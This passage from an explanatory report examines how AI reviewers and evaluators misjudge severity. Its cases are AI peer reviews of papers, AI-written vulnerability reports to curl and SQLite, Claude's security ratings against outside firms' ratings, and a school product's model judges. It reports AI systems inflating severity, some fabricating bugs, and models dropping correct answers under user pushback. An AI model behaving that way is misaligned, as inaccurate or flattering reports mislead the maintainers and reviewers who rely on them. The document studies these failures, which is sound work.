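Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the models and say that averaging by paper removes the imbalance. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating the results, but it doesn't correct for the models listing only the problems they rank as most important. Suppose a human and a model find the same ten problems in a paper, four of them significant. The human lists all ten, so 40% of the human's criticisms are significant. The model lists only the five it ranks as most important. If it ranks them well, those five include all four significant problems, so 80%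 of its criticisms are significant.

The cap may therefore explain much of the models' lead on significance. But it makes their lower correctness look worse, because a reviewer who reports only a few chosen points should be right more often than one who reports everything.

The models were prompted to report only significant problems, so including a problem amounted to calling it significant. Yet the scientists rated 32% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms as marginal or insignificant, along with 35% of Claude's and 34% of Gemini's. By this measure, the models overstated the severity of about a third of the real problems they reported. This estimate is rough because the models never gave severity ratings, and another scientist might have rated many of the same criticisms differently.

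Every AI review made at least two criticisms, although the prompt allowed a review to make none. This doesn't show that the models were padding their reviews, because nearly all the papers had real problems. For 78 of the 82 papers, the human reviewers had raised at least one point that passed all three tests.

### Correct but too severe

The scientists could also comment on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted the comments that named a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviewers, and counted 132 strengths and 260 weaknesses. The most common strength was rigour about statistics and methods. Scientists also liked that the models read the authors' code. One scientist admitted to rarely having time to do this.

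The most common weakness, with 54 comments, was not knowing a field's norms and so objecting to things its researchers accept. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh, unrealistic or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about reviewers saying something was missing when the paper contained it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is misjudged severity, more than factual error.

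Their leading example is a paper from LHCb, an experiment at the European particle-physics laboratory CERN. The physicists measured an asymmetry by fitting curves to their data. They used simulations to set some of the numbers that determine the curves' shape, but the paper did not list those numbers. GPT-5.2 objected that this made independent reproduction "infeasible even in principle". The scientist who rated the criticism agreed that the information was missing but called the criticism irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps the information internally, and nobody expects authors to release everything needed for a full reproduction, except in special cases.

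GPT-5.2 found a real omission but misjudged how much it mattered by the standards of particle physics. Whether it overstated the severity depends on the purpose of the review. An editor who wants to know whether the paper meets the field's standards can ignore the omission, but it may be as serious as GPT-5.2 said for an outsider who wants to check the measurement independently. Reviewers can use the field's norms to decide what to expect of authors, but those norms don't prove that the usual practice is harmless.

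In another example, it is less clear that Claude didn't know the field's norm. A study of farming and biodiversity used statistical models in which crop yield and related factors explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in the data. Claude objected to the use of these weak models to project species losses of up to 89% around the world. The scientist replied that "the AI does not understand how hard ecology is" and that 36% was impressive. But Claude's review had mentioned that low figures are common in this kind of analysis. Claude was objecting to the projections, and a result that is impressive for ecology can still be a poor basis for a global forecast.

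Some complaints about harshness were about whether the authors could act on the criticism. One paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to explain changes in the brains of patients. A criticism in Claude's review was that disease may alter gene activity. A scientist who assessed the review accepted this as accurate but called it unconstructive because the authors could not fix the problem. That is a good reason not to demand a new experiment, but an unfixable problem can still undermine a conclusion. Another scientist, apparently discussing the same paper, found a similar criticism in Gemini's review "highly compelling". It was that maps of healthy adult brains are especially unsuitable for studying conditions that begin in childhood, such as autism.

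Kim and colleagues have since built a public review service where authors can dispute a criticism, and the model then defends or withdraws it. This may help with unreasonable demands. But the experiments on sycophancy showed that models often abandon correct answers when a user objects, so a withdrawal is weak evidence that the criticism was too harsh.

### How the ratings fit with the comments

The scientists rated the AI criticisms as more significant than those of the best human reviewers, yet complained most about misjudged severity. This is partly because the significance rating measures whether a criticism addresses something important and would help to improve the paper, not whether it overstates the problem. When GPT-5.2 criticised a study of bacterial communities for claiming a universal pattern, the scientist wrote that the criticism was "harsh, but correct". A criticism like that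 can get the top rating for significance even if it exaggerates the problem.

The rating rules may also have hidden some exaggerated criticisms. Because any slight doubt made a criticism "not correct", a scientist could mark a real but overstated problem as an error, and it then received no significance rating. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which tests automatic fact-checking of peer reviews, provides some evidence that this happened. It reuses the scientists' ratings and reports that many of the criticisms they marked as incorrect were errors of judgement, not of fact. GPT-5.5 sorted the errors using the scientists' written reasons, and two of the researchers repeated the task on 178 criticisms and mostly agreed with it. The finding covers human and AI reviewers together, so it does not show that the models made more errors of this kind than human reviewers did.

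Exaggeration can lower a reviewer's correctness and raise its average significance score, which is how the AI reviewers differed from the best human ones. Suppose a reviewer makes ten criticisms, of which six are significant, two are marginal, and two describe marginal problems as disasters. If the scientist marks the two overstated ones as incorrect, the reviewer is correct 80% of the time, and the other eight have an average significance of (6 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 1.75. If the reviewer had described those two problems accurately, all ten criticisms would have been correct, with an average significance of (6 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 1.6.

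This can't account for the whole difference, because even with the incorrect criticisms included, the scientists rated 59% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as significant, compared with 50% of the best human reviewers'. The cap of five could explain the rest, or GPT-5.2 may have been better at finding important problems.

The comments also do not reliably show how common exaggeration was. The scientists gave 1,377 ratings of AI criticisms and wrote 100 comments about norms and harsh demands, but they could leave a harsh criticism without comment. Kim and colleagues did not make a similar count for the human reviewers, who may have been just as harsh.

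### How far experts agree

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every criticism. The two scientists agreed on whether the criticism was correct in 86% of the 908 cases. Both thought 743 of the criticisms were correct, but they gave the same significance rating to only 59.9% of these.

Some of that agreement is due to chance, because two people who often choose "significant" will often match. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

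κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scientists agreed about the significance of AI criticisms 59.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This kappa implies a chance agreement rate of about 48%, so the scientists agreed only about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic because kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall into one category. Agreement on the AI criticisms was 0.45 by that statistic, which they still describe as only moderate.

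Disagreement of this kind makes any single rating unreliable. It affects averages over hundreds of ratings less, because random differences tend to cancel out, so it probably didn't create the gap between GPT-5.2's 1.61 and the best human's 1.39. A bias shared by the scientists would not cancel out, and knowing which criticisms came from AI, as they could tell, could have biased them. The AI criticisms also had headings and quoted evidence, while the human ones were single paragraphs. This layout may have made the AI reviewers seem more careful, or the scientists may have rated them more harshly out of dislike for AI.

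Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that no one can reliably establish a paper's significance at the time of review. They propose that someone other than the critic check whether a problem justifies its influence on the decision. This check could catch over-escalation even if experts never agree on a scale of severity.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between experts. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper, and corrected the results for errors by the model that matched them. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of AI pairs and 3.4% of human pairs. Three models also rated the significance of the criticisms. Each pair of models agreed at least 85% of the time, but no model agreed with either group of scientists more than 65% of the time. The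 same harsh criticism from three models should therefore not count as three independent opinions.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. Of these, 81.8% were correct, almost the same as the 84.4% for criticisms that a human had also raised, which suggests that the models did not fill their reviews with invented problems. The criticisms that only the AI raised were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

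### Do longer reviews contain more bad criticism?

Kim and colleagues used their data on 78 of the papers to build a test called PeerReview Bench. A model judges each criticism in an AI review. Precision is the share it rates as correct, significant and well supported, so both trivial and false criticisms lower it. Recall is the share of the human reviewers' best criticisms that the AI review also makes.

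| Reviewer | Maximum criticisms | Average number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| OpenAIReview, which uses Claude Opus 4.7 | No cap | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% |

The results for Claude suggest that longer reviews are less precise. OpenAIReview, a public review service, made about 14 more criticisms per paper than Claude did with a cap of five, and the judge accepted only about half of the extra ones. Recall rose by two points, which means that few of the extra criticisms matched the best ones in the human reviews. But besides having no cap, the service uses its own prompts and procedure, which may encourage minor criticisms.

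The comparison for GPT-5.4 is cleaner because the review system was the same and only the cap changed. When the cap was tripled, GPT-5.4 wrote about twice as many criticisms, and its precision did not fall. On average, it stopped well short of both caps, so it was not just filling the available space. Longer reviews are therefore not always less precise. Testing Claude Opus 4.7 in the same system with a higher cap would show whether the two models really differ.

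These precision figures are probably too high, at least for GPT models. The scientists judged that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed all three tests, but its benchmark precision with the same cap was 88.9%. The figures were 53.1% and 75.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 50.2% and 53.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The judge's instructions set a low bar for significance, so a complaint about an undefined label in a figure would typically count. If the judge accepts nearly everything GPT-5.4 writes, it may also miss a decline in quality as the reviews get longer.

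Kim and colleagues examined the mistakes GPT-5.4 made when judging criticisms that two scientists had rated. It accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, ten of them written by AI reviewers. In one of these, Gemini claimed that a paper's method was "mathematically impossible" because it tried to infer absolute quantities from relative ones. The scientists rejected this because the paper corrected for that problem, but GPT-5.4 accepted it, apparently because the technical language sounded convincing. Most of the criticisms that GPT-5.4 wrongly called incorrect (29 of 41) came from human reviewers, some of whom had expressed a valid point loosely.

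Using such a judge to filter reviews removes good criticisms as well as flawed ones. When GPT-5.4 screened sets of three human reviews, the number of criticisms that failed at least one of the scientists' tests fell from 14.6 to 5.3 per paper. But the number of good criticisms that only one reviewer had raised also fell, from 3.9 to 1.9.

### A conference that gave every paper an AI review

The scientists in that study rated reviews of other people's work. The people who receive reviews may judge them differently. AAAI, a major conference on artificial intelligence, added an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, then surveyed recipients. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the survey.

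To write each review, GPT-5 looked separately for problems with the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, then combined the results into a draft. It then checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. Each paper also had at least two human reviews, and everyone could see which review came from AI.

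Authors and members of the programme committee could then rate statements about each review on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses and compared the averages for AI and human reviews. AI reviews did better on six of nine questions. They scored 0.67 points higher on identifying technical errors, 0.61 on raising points the respondent had not considered, and 0.48 on thoroughness. They did worse on overemphasising minor issues (−0.38), making technical errors of their own (−0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (−0.11).

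A difference of 0.38 is modest but real, equivalent to 38 of every 100 respondents moving one step towards agreeing that the review overemphasised minor issues, for example from "neutral" to "agree". It doesn't show whether most respondents thought the AI reviews had this fault, because they could have disagreed with the statement on average, but less strongly than for human reviews.

The survey can show that readers found the balance wrong, but not whether the cause was trivial criticisms, inflated severity or emphasis. The scientists' ratings can separate trivial criticisms from important ones but provide little information about the wording.

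The averages also combine authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews and 65% of those about human reviews. Suppose authors' answers on thoroughness averaged 0 and committee members' averaged 1, for AI and human reviews alike. The AI average would be 0.71 and the human average 0.35, even though neither group saw any difference between AI and human reviews. Biswas and colleagues also compared the groups separately and found that authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Mixing the groups therefore does not fully explain the preference, but the combined figures do not reliably show its size.

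The survey was voluntary, and Biswas and colleagues warn about self-selection. They received roughly one response about an AI review for every eleven papers, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round got the survey with the decision. They could blame a human reviewer's low score, but the AI reviewer had not given one. Yet authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, so disappointment can't fully explain this view.

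The labels may also have affected the answers. Readers who expect AI to be pedantic may notice trivial remarks in an AI review that they would excuse from a person, while those who expect little from AI may be impressed by an ordinary review. More than half of the respondents said the AI reviews showed abilities beyond what they had expected. Hiding who wrote each review would remove this problem, provided the reviews had the same layout.

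In 320 written comments, the most frequent criticism specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Nitpicking and excessive length were also common complaints. One author who praised the review's thoroughness said it leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". GPT-5.4 devised the categories and sorted the comments into them, and dissatisfied people are more likely to write comments. Still, the complaints match the survey answers and resemble what the scientists said about field norms.

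Another experiment by Biswas and colleagues suggests that the system's final review can be too long and still leave out important problems that the system has already found. They planted one error in each of 783 copies of published papers and had the system review them. The full system found 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Of the errors concerning a paper's significance, the stage devoted to significance found 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%. In the other four categories, the final review caught at least as many errors as the dedicated stage.

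There was little sign that the AI reviews led committee members to overreact. Only 13.8% of respondents said that an AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. These are self-reports, so they don't rule out a subtler influence. The reviews gave no score, which may have helped prevent overreaction because committee members had to read the criticisms and decide how much weight to give them.

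### Motive

Neither study varied the audience, so neither can show whether the models exaggerated to please their readers or to look thorough. Kim and colleagues' prompt warned the models that experts would check their claims and that unsupported criticism would damage their credibility. The warning should discourage models from inventing problems to look thorough, but every AI review was written with it in the prompt, so we don't know what the models would have written without it.

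The AAAI system's design could produce minor criticisms regardless of who read the reviews. It searched every paper for five kinds of weakness, and its reviews had to include a detailed list of weaknesses. Respondents could see the reviews, but they couldn't tell whether the nitpicking came from GPT-5 itself or from these instructions.

The complaints about field norms favour the ignorance explanation described earlier over its rivals, but they don't establish it. The particle physicist knew that GPT-5.2 had made an inappropriate demand but didn't know why. Repeating the LHCb review with a prompt that explains what CERN keeps internal would help show whether ignorance was the cause.

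## What deployed evaluators report in practice

Unlike most criticisms of a paper, a reported security flaw eventually gets a verdict from the software's maintainers, who have to decide whether it is a vulnerability (a bug that an attacker could use to do harm), an ordinary bug, or not a bug at all. Their verdicts are still judgements, but they know the program well and have to fix whatever they accept.

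### From invented reports to overrated bugs

One of the fullest public records comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes regularly about the reports the project receives. In the talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) examined an invented report that cited a function that does not exist, a crash that does not happen, and a made-up debugging session as proof. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he recalls that junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026.

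Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, although AI had some part in all of the hundreds of reports that arrived in recent months. Reports are now typically accurate, and many include a working demonstration of the bug. But the models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating a vulnerability's severity. Stenberg adds that human reporters have the same weakness.

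The share of reports that turn out to be vulnerabilities has changed less than this improvement suggests. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* letter of December 13, 2025 describes a week in which curl received six reports, two of them clearly invented and one a real problem. His letter of April 11, 2026 describes a week in which it received seven and confirmed one, but the reports were of high quality, and those it rejected tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of Stenberg's April post, puts the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, close to the share in both weeks. Someone who counted only confirmed vulnerabilities might therefore conclude that AI reports had hardly improved.

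Overrated bugs can also take more of a maintainer's time than invented ones. A maintainer can quickly search for a function and find that it does not exist, but deciding whether a real bug endangers anyone takes hours or days, by Stenberg's estimate. Many of the reports describe bugs that depend on a sequence of options no real application is likely to use. Others describe a fault that occurs every time, so any developer whose program was affected would notice it at once. The models in the CVSS study made a similar mistake when they treated possible harm as demonstrated harm.

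### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

In November 2026, curl received an unusually clean sample of a model's findings. It had enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, scans important open-source software for security flaws. An automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, and listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

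| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the findings, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. One finding was completely wrong, and its recommended fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described into correct code. The maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

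The scanner overstated severity, but mostly only slightly. It gave 44 of the 45 findings the lowest rating a vulnerability can have, and curl's maintainers moved most of them one step lower. The scanner also classified 23 other findings as ordinary bugs, so it did distinguish bugs from vulnerabilities, but it used a lower threshold for vulnerabilities than the maintainers did.

The share of claimed vulnerabilities that were ordinary bugs rose from about 43% in earlier reports that year to 80%, partly because curl's maintainers had recently adopted a stricter definition of a low-severity vulnerability. Individual verdicts can change too. In the letter of April 18, 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability and then deciding that it was just a bug.

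curl is also an unusual program, because people and tools have searched its code so thoroughly that few serious flaws are left to find. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model scanned it in May, it found a single low-severity vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed about whether this reflected the model's limits or curl's robustness. A scanner with the same habits might overrate a smaller share of its findings in a less well-tested program.

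The same service had already found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer that was uploading data to it. The curl project rated the flaw high, a level it had used only twice since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026). It chose high rather than critical because a successful attack was so unlikely. Maintainers who had learned to discount everything from the service might have dismissed this report.

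Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and excessively long, often running to hundreds of lines, no matter how simple the problem is. This length doesn't raise the stated severity, but readers can no longer take a long explanation as a sign that a problem is serious.

### Fictitious vulnerabilities with critical scores

Invented reports were still appearing in some places in July 2026, when a new account on the code-hosting site GitHub published a batch of security advisories, many of them about the database program SQLite. The advisories had entries in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security company JFrog checked them. Its researchers compared the claims with SQLite's source code, compiled the versions named, and ran each advisory's demonstration with a tool that detects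 memory errors. Of 55 advisories from the account, 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug.

One advisory attributed a flaw to a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, well after the release of the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. A third listed a later version as fixed, although the file had not changed between the two versions.

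Official bodies nevertheless gave these entries high severity scores. The US government's vulnerability database listed the nonexistent flaw in the missing function at 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which distributes Linux, first scored it 10.0 and a day later lowered it to 7.6, which still counts as high. Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE, which runs the catalogue, seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

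These scores are better evidence about the scoring process than about language models. A bug can enter the catalogue without anyone reproducing it, so assessors may be rating only a description. Berger's evidence that AI wrote the advisories includes the output of an AI-text detector, which is weak evidence, and a person may have deliberately asked for the fabrications. But many companies automatically open an urgent ticket when a critical entry appears, so a fictitious flaw can cause over-escalation even if no model examined the code.

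Official ratings are an imperfect standard for judging models. In 2025, Enterprise Security Tech reported JFrog's finding that only 12% of the catalogue entries labelled critical were exploitable. JFrog sells security products, and ease of exploitation is only one part of severity, but the figure is some evidence that human assessors often inflated severity too.

### Money and credit

Exaggeration in an AI finding can come partly from the person who submits it. People choose which findings to submit, and many benefit from an alarming one. SQLite's developers point out that some hackers earn rewards based on the number and severity of the catalogue entries they write. Someone with that incentive can ask a model for the most alarming account of a bug, or run it many times and submit only the most severe result.

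The end of curl's rewards was a rough test of this explanation. Invented reports became rare within months, but models were also improving quickly, so the missing money may not have been the reason. By April, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. Stenberg wrote in a letter of March 13, 2026 that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward. People still presented bugs as vulnerabilities after the payments ended, so money can't be the whole explanation. But reporters could still get public credit for a discovery, and Anthropic still had an interest in showing that its scanner finds vulnerabilities.

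The process also hides understated problems. Stenberg considers it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, but a vulnerability that a model misclassifies as an ordinary bug may never reach the people who handle security reports. Any such errors in the scanner's email would be among the 23 findings reported as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg wrote about the other 45.

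### How often experts lowered Claude's ratings

Anthropic has published several comparisons of Claude's severity ratings for its own findings with outside experts' ratings. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported on 198 vulnerability reports that contractors had checked by hand. The contractors chose the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

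Carlini and colleagues filtered these reports before the contractors saw them. They had a second copy of the model read each report and confirm that the bug was "real and interesting", which removed technically valid problems that would affect almost nobody. They then sent the most severe findings to the contractors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that the 89% figure does not show how often the model flagged sound code.

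Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports less favorable results. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical. The other 493, or 31% of the real ones, did not keep a high or critical rating. Because the sample included only findings the model had rated highly, it could show few cases where the model understated severity. Even a model that erred equally often in both directions would have seemed to exaggerate.

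By November, Anthropic (2026) had a comparison covering all four levels and 1,868 findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The table groups the results by Claude's rating.

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm agreed | Firm rated it lower | Firm rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 | 132 | – |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 2 | 35 |
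| Low | 34 | 27 | – | 7 |

Overall agreement between Claude and the firms was 88%. When they disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. The disagreement was concentrated at the top of the scale, where the firms lowered 44% of Claude's critical ratings, usually to high. At the medium level, the firms raised far more ratings than they lowered, so Claude did not overstate severity at every level.

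This table almost certainly understates the inflation. It contains 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and the firms rated medium or low, but it would contain at least 493 if it included all the May results. The firms may have revised some ratings since May, but a more likely reason is that the table includes only findings that Anthropic has disclosed or plans to disclose, and Anthropic prioritizes severe ones. The table would therefore often omit findings that a firm cut to medium but keep those that a firm raised from medium to high. This selection could also explain the many raised ratings in the medium row.

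Anthropic says the firms give lower ratings because they take into account each project's own rules about severity, which Claude cannot see when it rates a finding. Scientists similarly complained that AI peer reviews showed ignorance of their field's norms. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, proposes a way to check Anthropic's explanation, and complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the measurements behind them. As a result, nobody outside can tell what drives Claude's higher scores or whether everyone used the same standard. Seeing Claude's rating before choosing their own would also tend to increase the firms' agreement with it, but the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) leave open whether they did.

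The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed as real, whereas curl accepted only 11% of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities. These figures can both be accurate because much of the gap comes from definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because it falls outside the threats their project tries to guard against. By a similar standard, 91% of the scanner's findings in curl were real.

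### Twenty-one evaluators in a school product

A company that controls both a product and its evaluators can study false alarms without the incentives that outside reporters have. MagicSchool makes AI tools that millions of teachers use, and it uses separate model judges to check the tools' output for failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 of these judges, each of which checks for a single kind of failure, such as a factual error, excessive praise or shallow reasoning. When a judge flags a case, an analyst decides whether the product needs to change.

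As the product matured, real failures became rare and false alarms made up most of the queue, which is what the base-rate argument predicts. Over six months, the judges recorded about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined every failure and confirmed only 6% of them. Once, after a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate to find out that the answers had not become worse.

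Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

- **They required repeated judgements to agree.** Most judges now assess a case up to three, four or five times and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost down.
- **They chose a model for each judge.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited most questions of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 suited mathematics and structure.
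- **They softened many of the instructions.** Depending on the judge, the new wording required a clear violation, required that the fault dominate the response, or replaced a checklist with a judgement of the whole response.

Counting a problem only when every run flags it reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If each run wrongly flags a sound response with probability f, and the runs are independent, all k runs will flag it with probability fᵏ, or 0.001 when f = 0.1 and k = 3. Under the same assumption, three runs will all flag a real failure only 73% of the time if each catches it 90% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

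Checklists, by contrast, increase false alarms, because each item is another chance to raise one. If a judge wrongly applies each of ten items to 2% of sound responses, and the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of them. MagicSchool's old instructions on excessive praise told the judge to fail a response for three compliments close together, so it flagged warm responses that also gave a student specific corrections. The judge was following its instructions, which are enough to explain its harshness without assuming that it was trying to seem thorough.

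The team tested the old and new versions on 2,482 artificial cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The 21 judges assessed 2,482 cases, making about 52,000 judgements in each run. The false-alarm rate per judgement fell from about 7.6% to less than 0.1%, but about half of the remaining flags were still wrong because real failures were so rare. The judges for shallow reasoning and for signs of AI-style writing produced about 61% of the original flags. Each had flagged over 40% of the cases, and a judge with a vague standard such as "shallow" can find fault with almost anything. The judges for student safety and factual accuracy had each flagged less than 2%.

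To check that the judges still caught serious failures while flagging less overall, the team wrote or generated 570 responses with unmistakable failures. Before the changes, individual judges caught between 73% and 100% of the failures meant for them. Afterwards, every judge caught all of them. The judge that checks mathematics had the lowest initial rate. It improved after the team strengthened its instructions, and it was one of two judges that flagged slightly more ordinary cases than before.

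These results probably make the new system look better than it is. Rohlfs and colleagues measured the fall in flags on the same cases they had used to adjust the judges, and they audited the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Some judges had as few as 12 severe cases, so a perfect score is compatible with a true hit rate of about 74%. Testing on severe cases also doesn't measure whether the judges still catch moderate failures. Six judges now flag a fault only if it dominates the response, so some responses that used to count as failures pass. All six deal with style or quality of argument, where the change is easier to defend than it would be for student safety.

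### What accepting a comment means

Developers who use AI code review provide another kind of field evidence when they accept some comments and ignore others. Their choices show which comments they found worth acting on. As with the design comments mentioned earlier, these may differ from the comments that were correct.

In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why developers' responses to review comments can differ from whether the comments are correct. They studied the internal code-review system of a global internet company, where developers can accept a comment, reject it, or take no action, which the system records as "ignore". Under a tight deadline, developers tend to ignore most comments, including some they should accept. Models also often describe invented problems in an authoritative tone, so a junior developer may accept a false comment that a senior colleague would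 have to spend time disproving.

Even a correctly rejected comment may be true. Yu and colleagues count a comment as low quality if the change would take much more effort than it is worth, such as a trivial renaming. A count of rejections therefore cannot separate real but minor problems from invented ones.

The researchers wanted to train a model to remove bad comments before developers saw them, so they needed better labels than the raw feedback from busy developers. Senior engineers labelled a small sample, and the researchers used it to select a group of models that relabelled the rest of the feedback. A filter trained on the cleaned labels wrongly removed up to 75.5% fewer good comments than one trained on the raw feedback.

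curl's experience suggests that models can be useful reviewers even when their severity ratings are poor. Stenberg's *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026) credits AI scanning tools with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, of which perhaps a dozen or more concerned confirmed vulnerabilities. Review bots also comment on proposed changes to the code, and regularly point out problems that the maintainers then fix. A reviewer can ask for a correction before a change goes in without claiming that the mistake is a security emergency, so an inflated severity rating does less damage there.

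A missing fix is also a poor measure of error. By November, maintainers had patched 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them, but many of the rest were still waiting for someone with time to review them. To estimate how many ignored findings were wrong, an expert would have to examine a random sample of them without seeing what the maintainers had done.

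## Harshness measured as a property of the rater

A label such as "critical" applies to one finding, but many evaluators give a single score to the whole piece of work. Exam boards have long known that two competent people can give the same essay very different scores, partly because some raters are harsher than others. Measurement researchers call this harshness "rater severity", which is easy to confuse with the severity of a problem.

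### Two judges with the same ranking

Suppose that human raters and two model judges score five essays out of 1,000.

| Essay | Humans | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| 2 | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| 3 | 600 | 700 | 500 |
| 4 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 5 | 400 | 500 | 300 |
| Average | 640 | 700 | 500 |

The judges rank the essays identically, but B gives every essay 200 points less than A. On average, A scores 60 points above the humans and B scores 140 below them. If the pass mark is 600, A passes four essays, as the humans do, and B passes two.

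Researchers often validate a judge by its correlation with human scores:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(h − h̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²]

Here x is the judge's score for an essay, h is the human score, and x̄ and h̄ are their averages. The formula uses only the distance between each score and that rater's own average. A's score for essay 1 is 200 points above A's average, and B's score is 200 points above B's average, so the gap between the judges disappears. A constant gap cancels out in this way however many essays the judges score. Both judges have a correlation of 0.94 with the human scores.

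### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages reveals the gap here because both judges scored the same essays. In a large exam each rater sees only some of them, and a rater who happens to get a weak batch will have a low average without being harsh. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, separates these two explanations. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to 17 models that rated summaries of news articles. With slightly different letters, their version is

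log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

- **Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁** is the probability that a rater gives the score k, divided by the probability of the next score down.
- **θ** is the quality of the work.
- **α** is the harshness of the rater.
- **δ** is the difficulty of the criterion. High marks may be harder to get for coherence than for fluency, for example.
- **τₖ** is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Raters may give a 5 in place of a 4 less readily than a 3 in place of a 2.

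Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are zero for the step from 3 to 4. A rater with a harshness of 0 then has log-odds of 1, so a 4 is 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If the choice is between those two scores, this rater gives the 4 about 73% of the time. A rater with a harshness of 1 has log-odds of 0 and gives it half the time. For an essay with a quality of 2, the figures rise to 88% and 73%. Both raters are more likely to give the better essay a 4, but the harsher one does so only as often as the other rater gives the weaker essay a 4.

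Software estimates rater harshness and essay quality together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. It can distinguish a harsh rater from one who was given weak essays, as long as the raters' batches overlap enough to link them. The scores establish only the differences in harshness between raters, so the researcher has to choose whose harshness counts as zero.

### Twelve judges and the same essays

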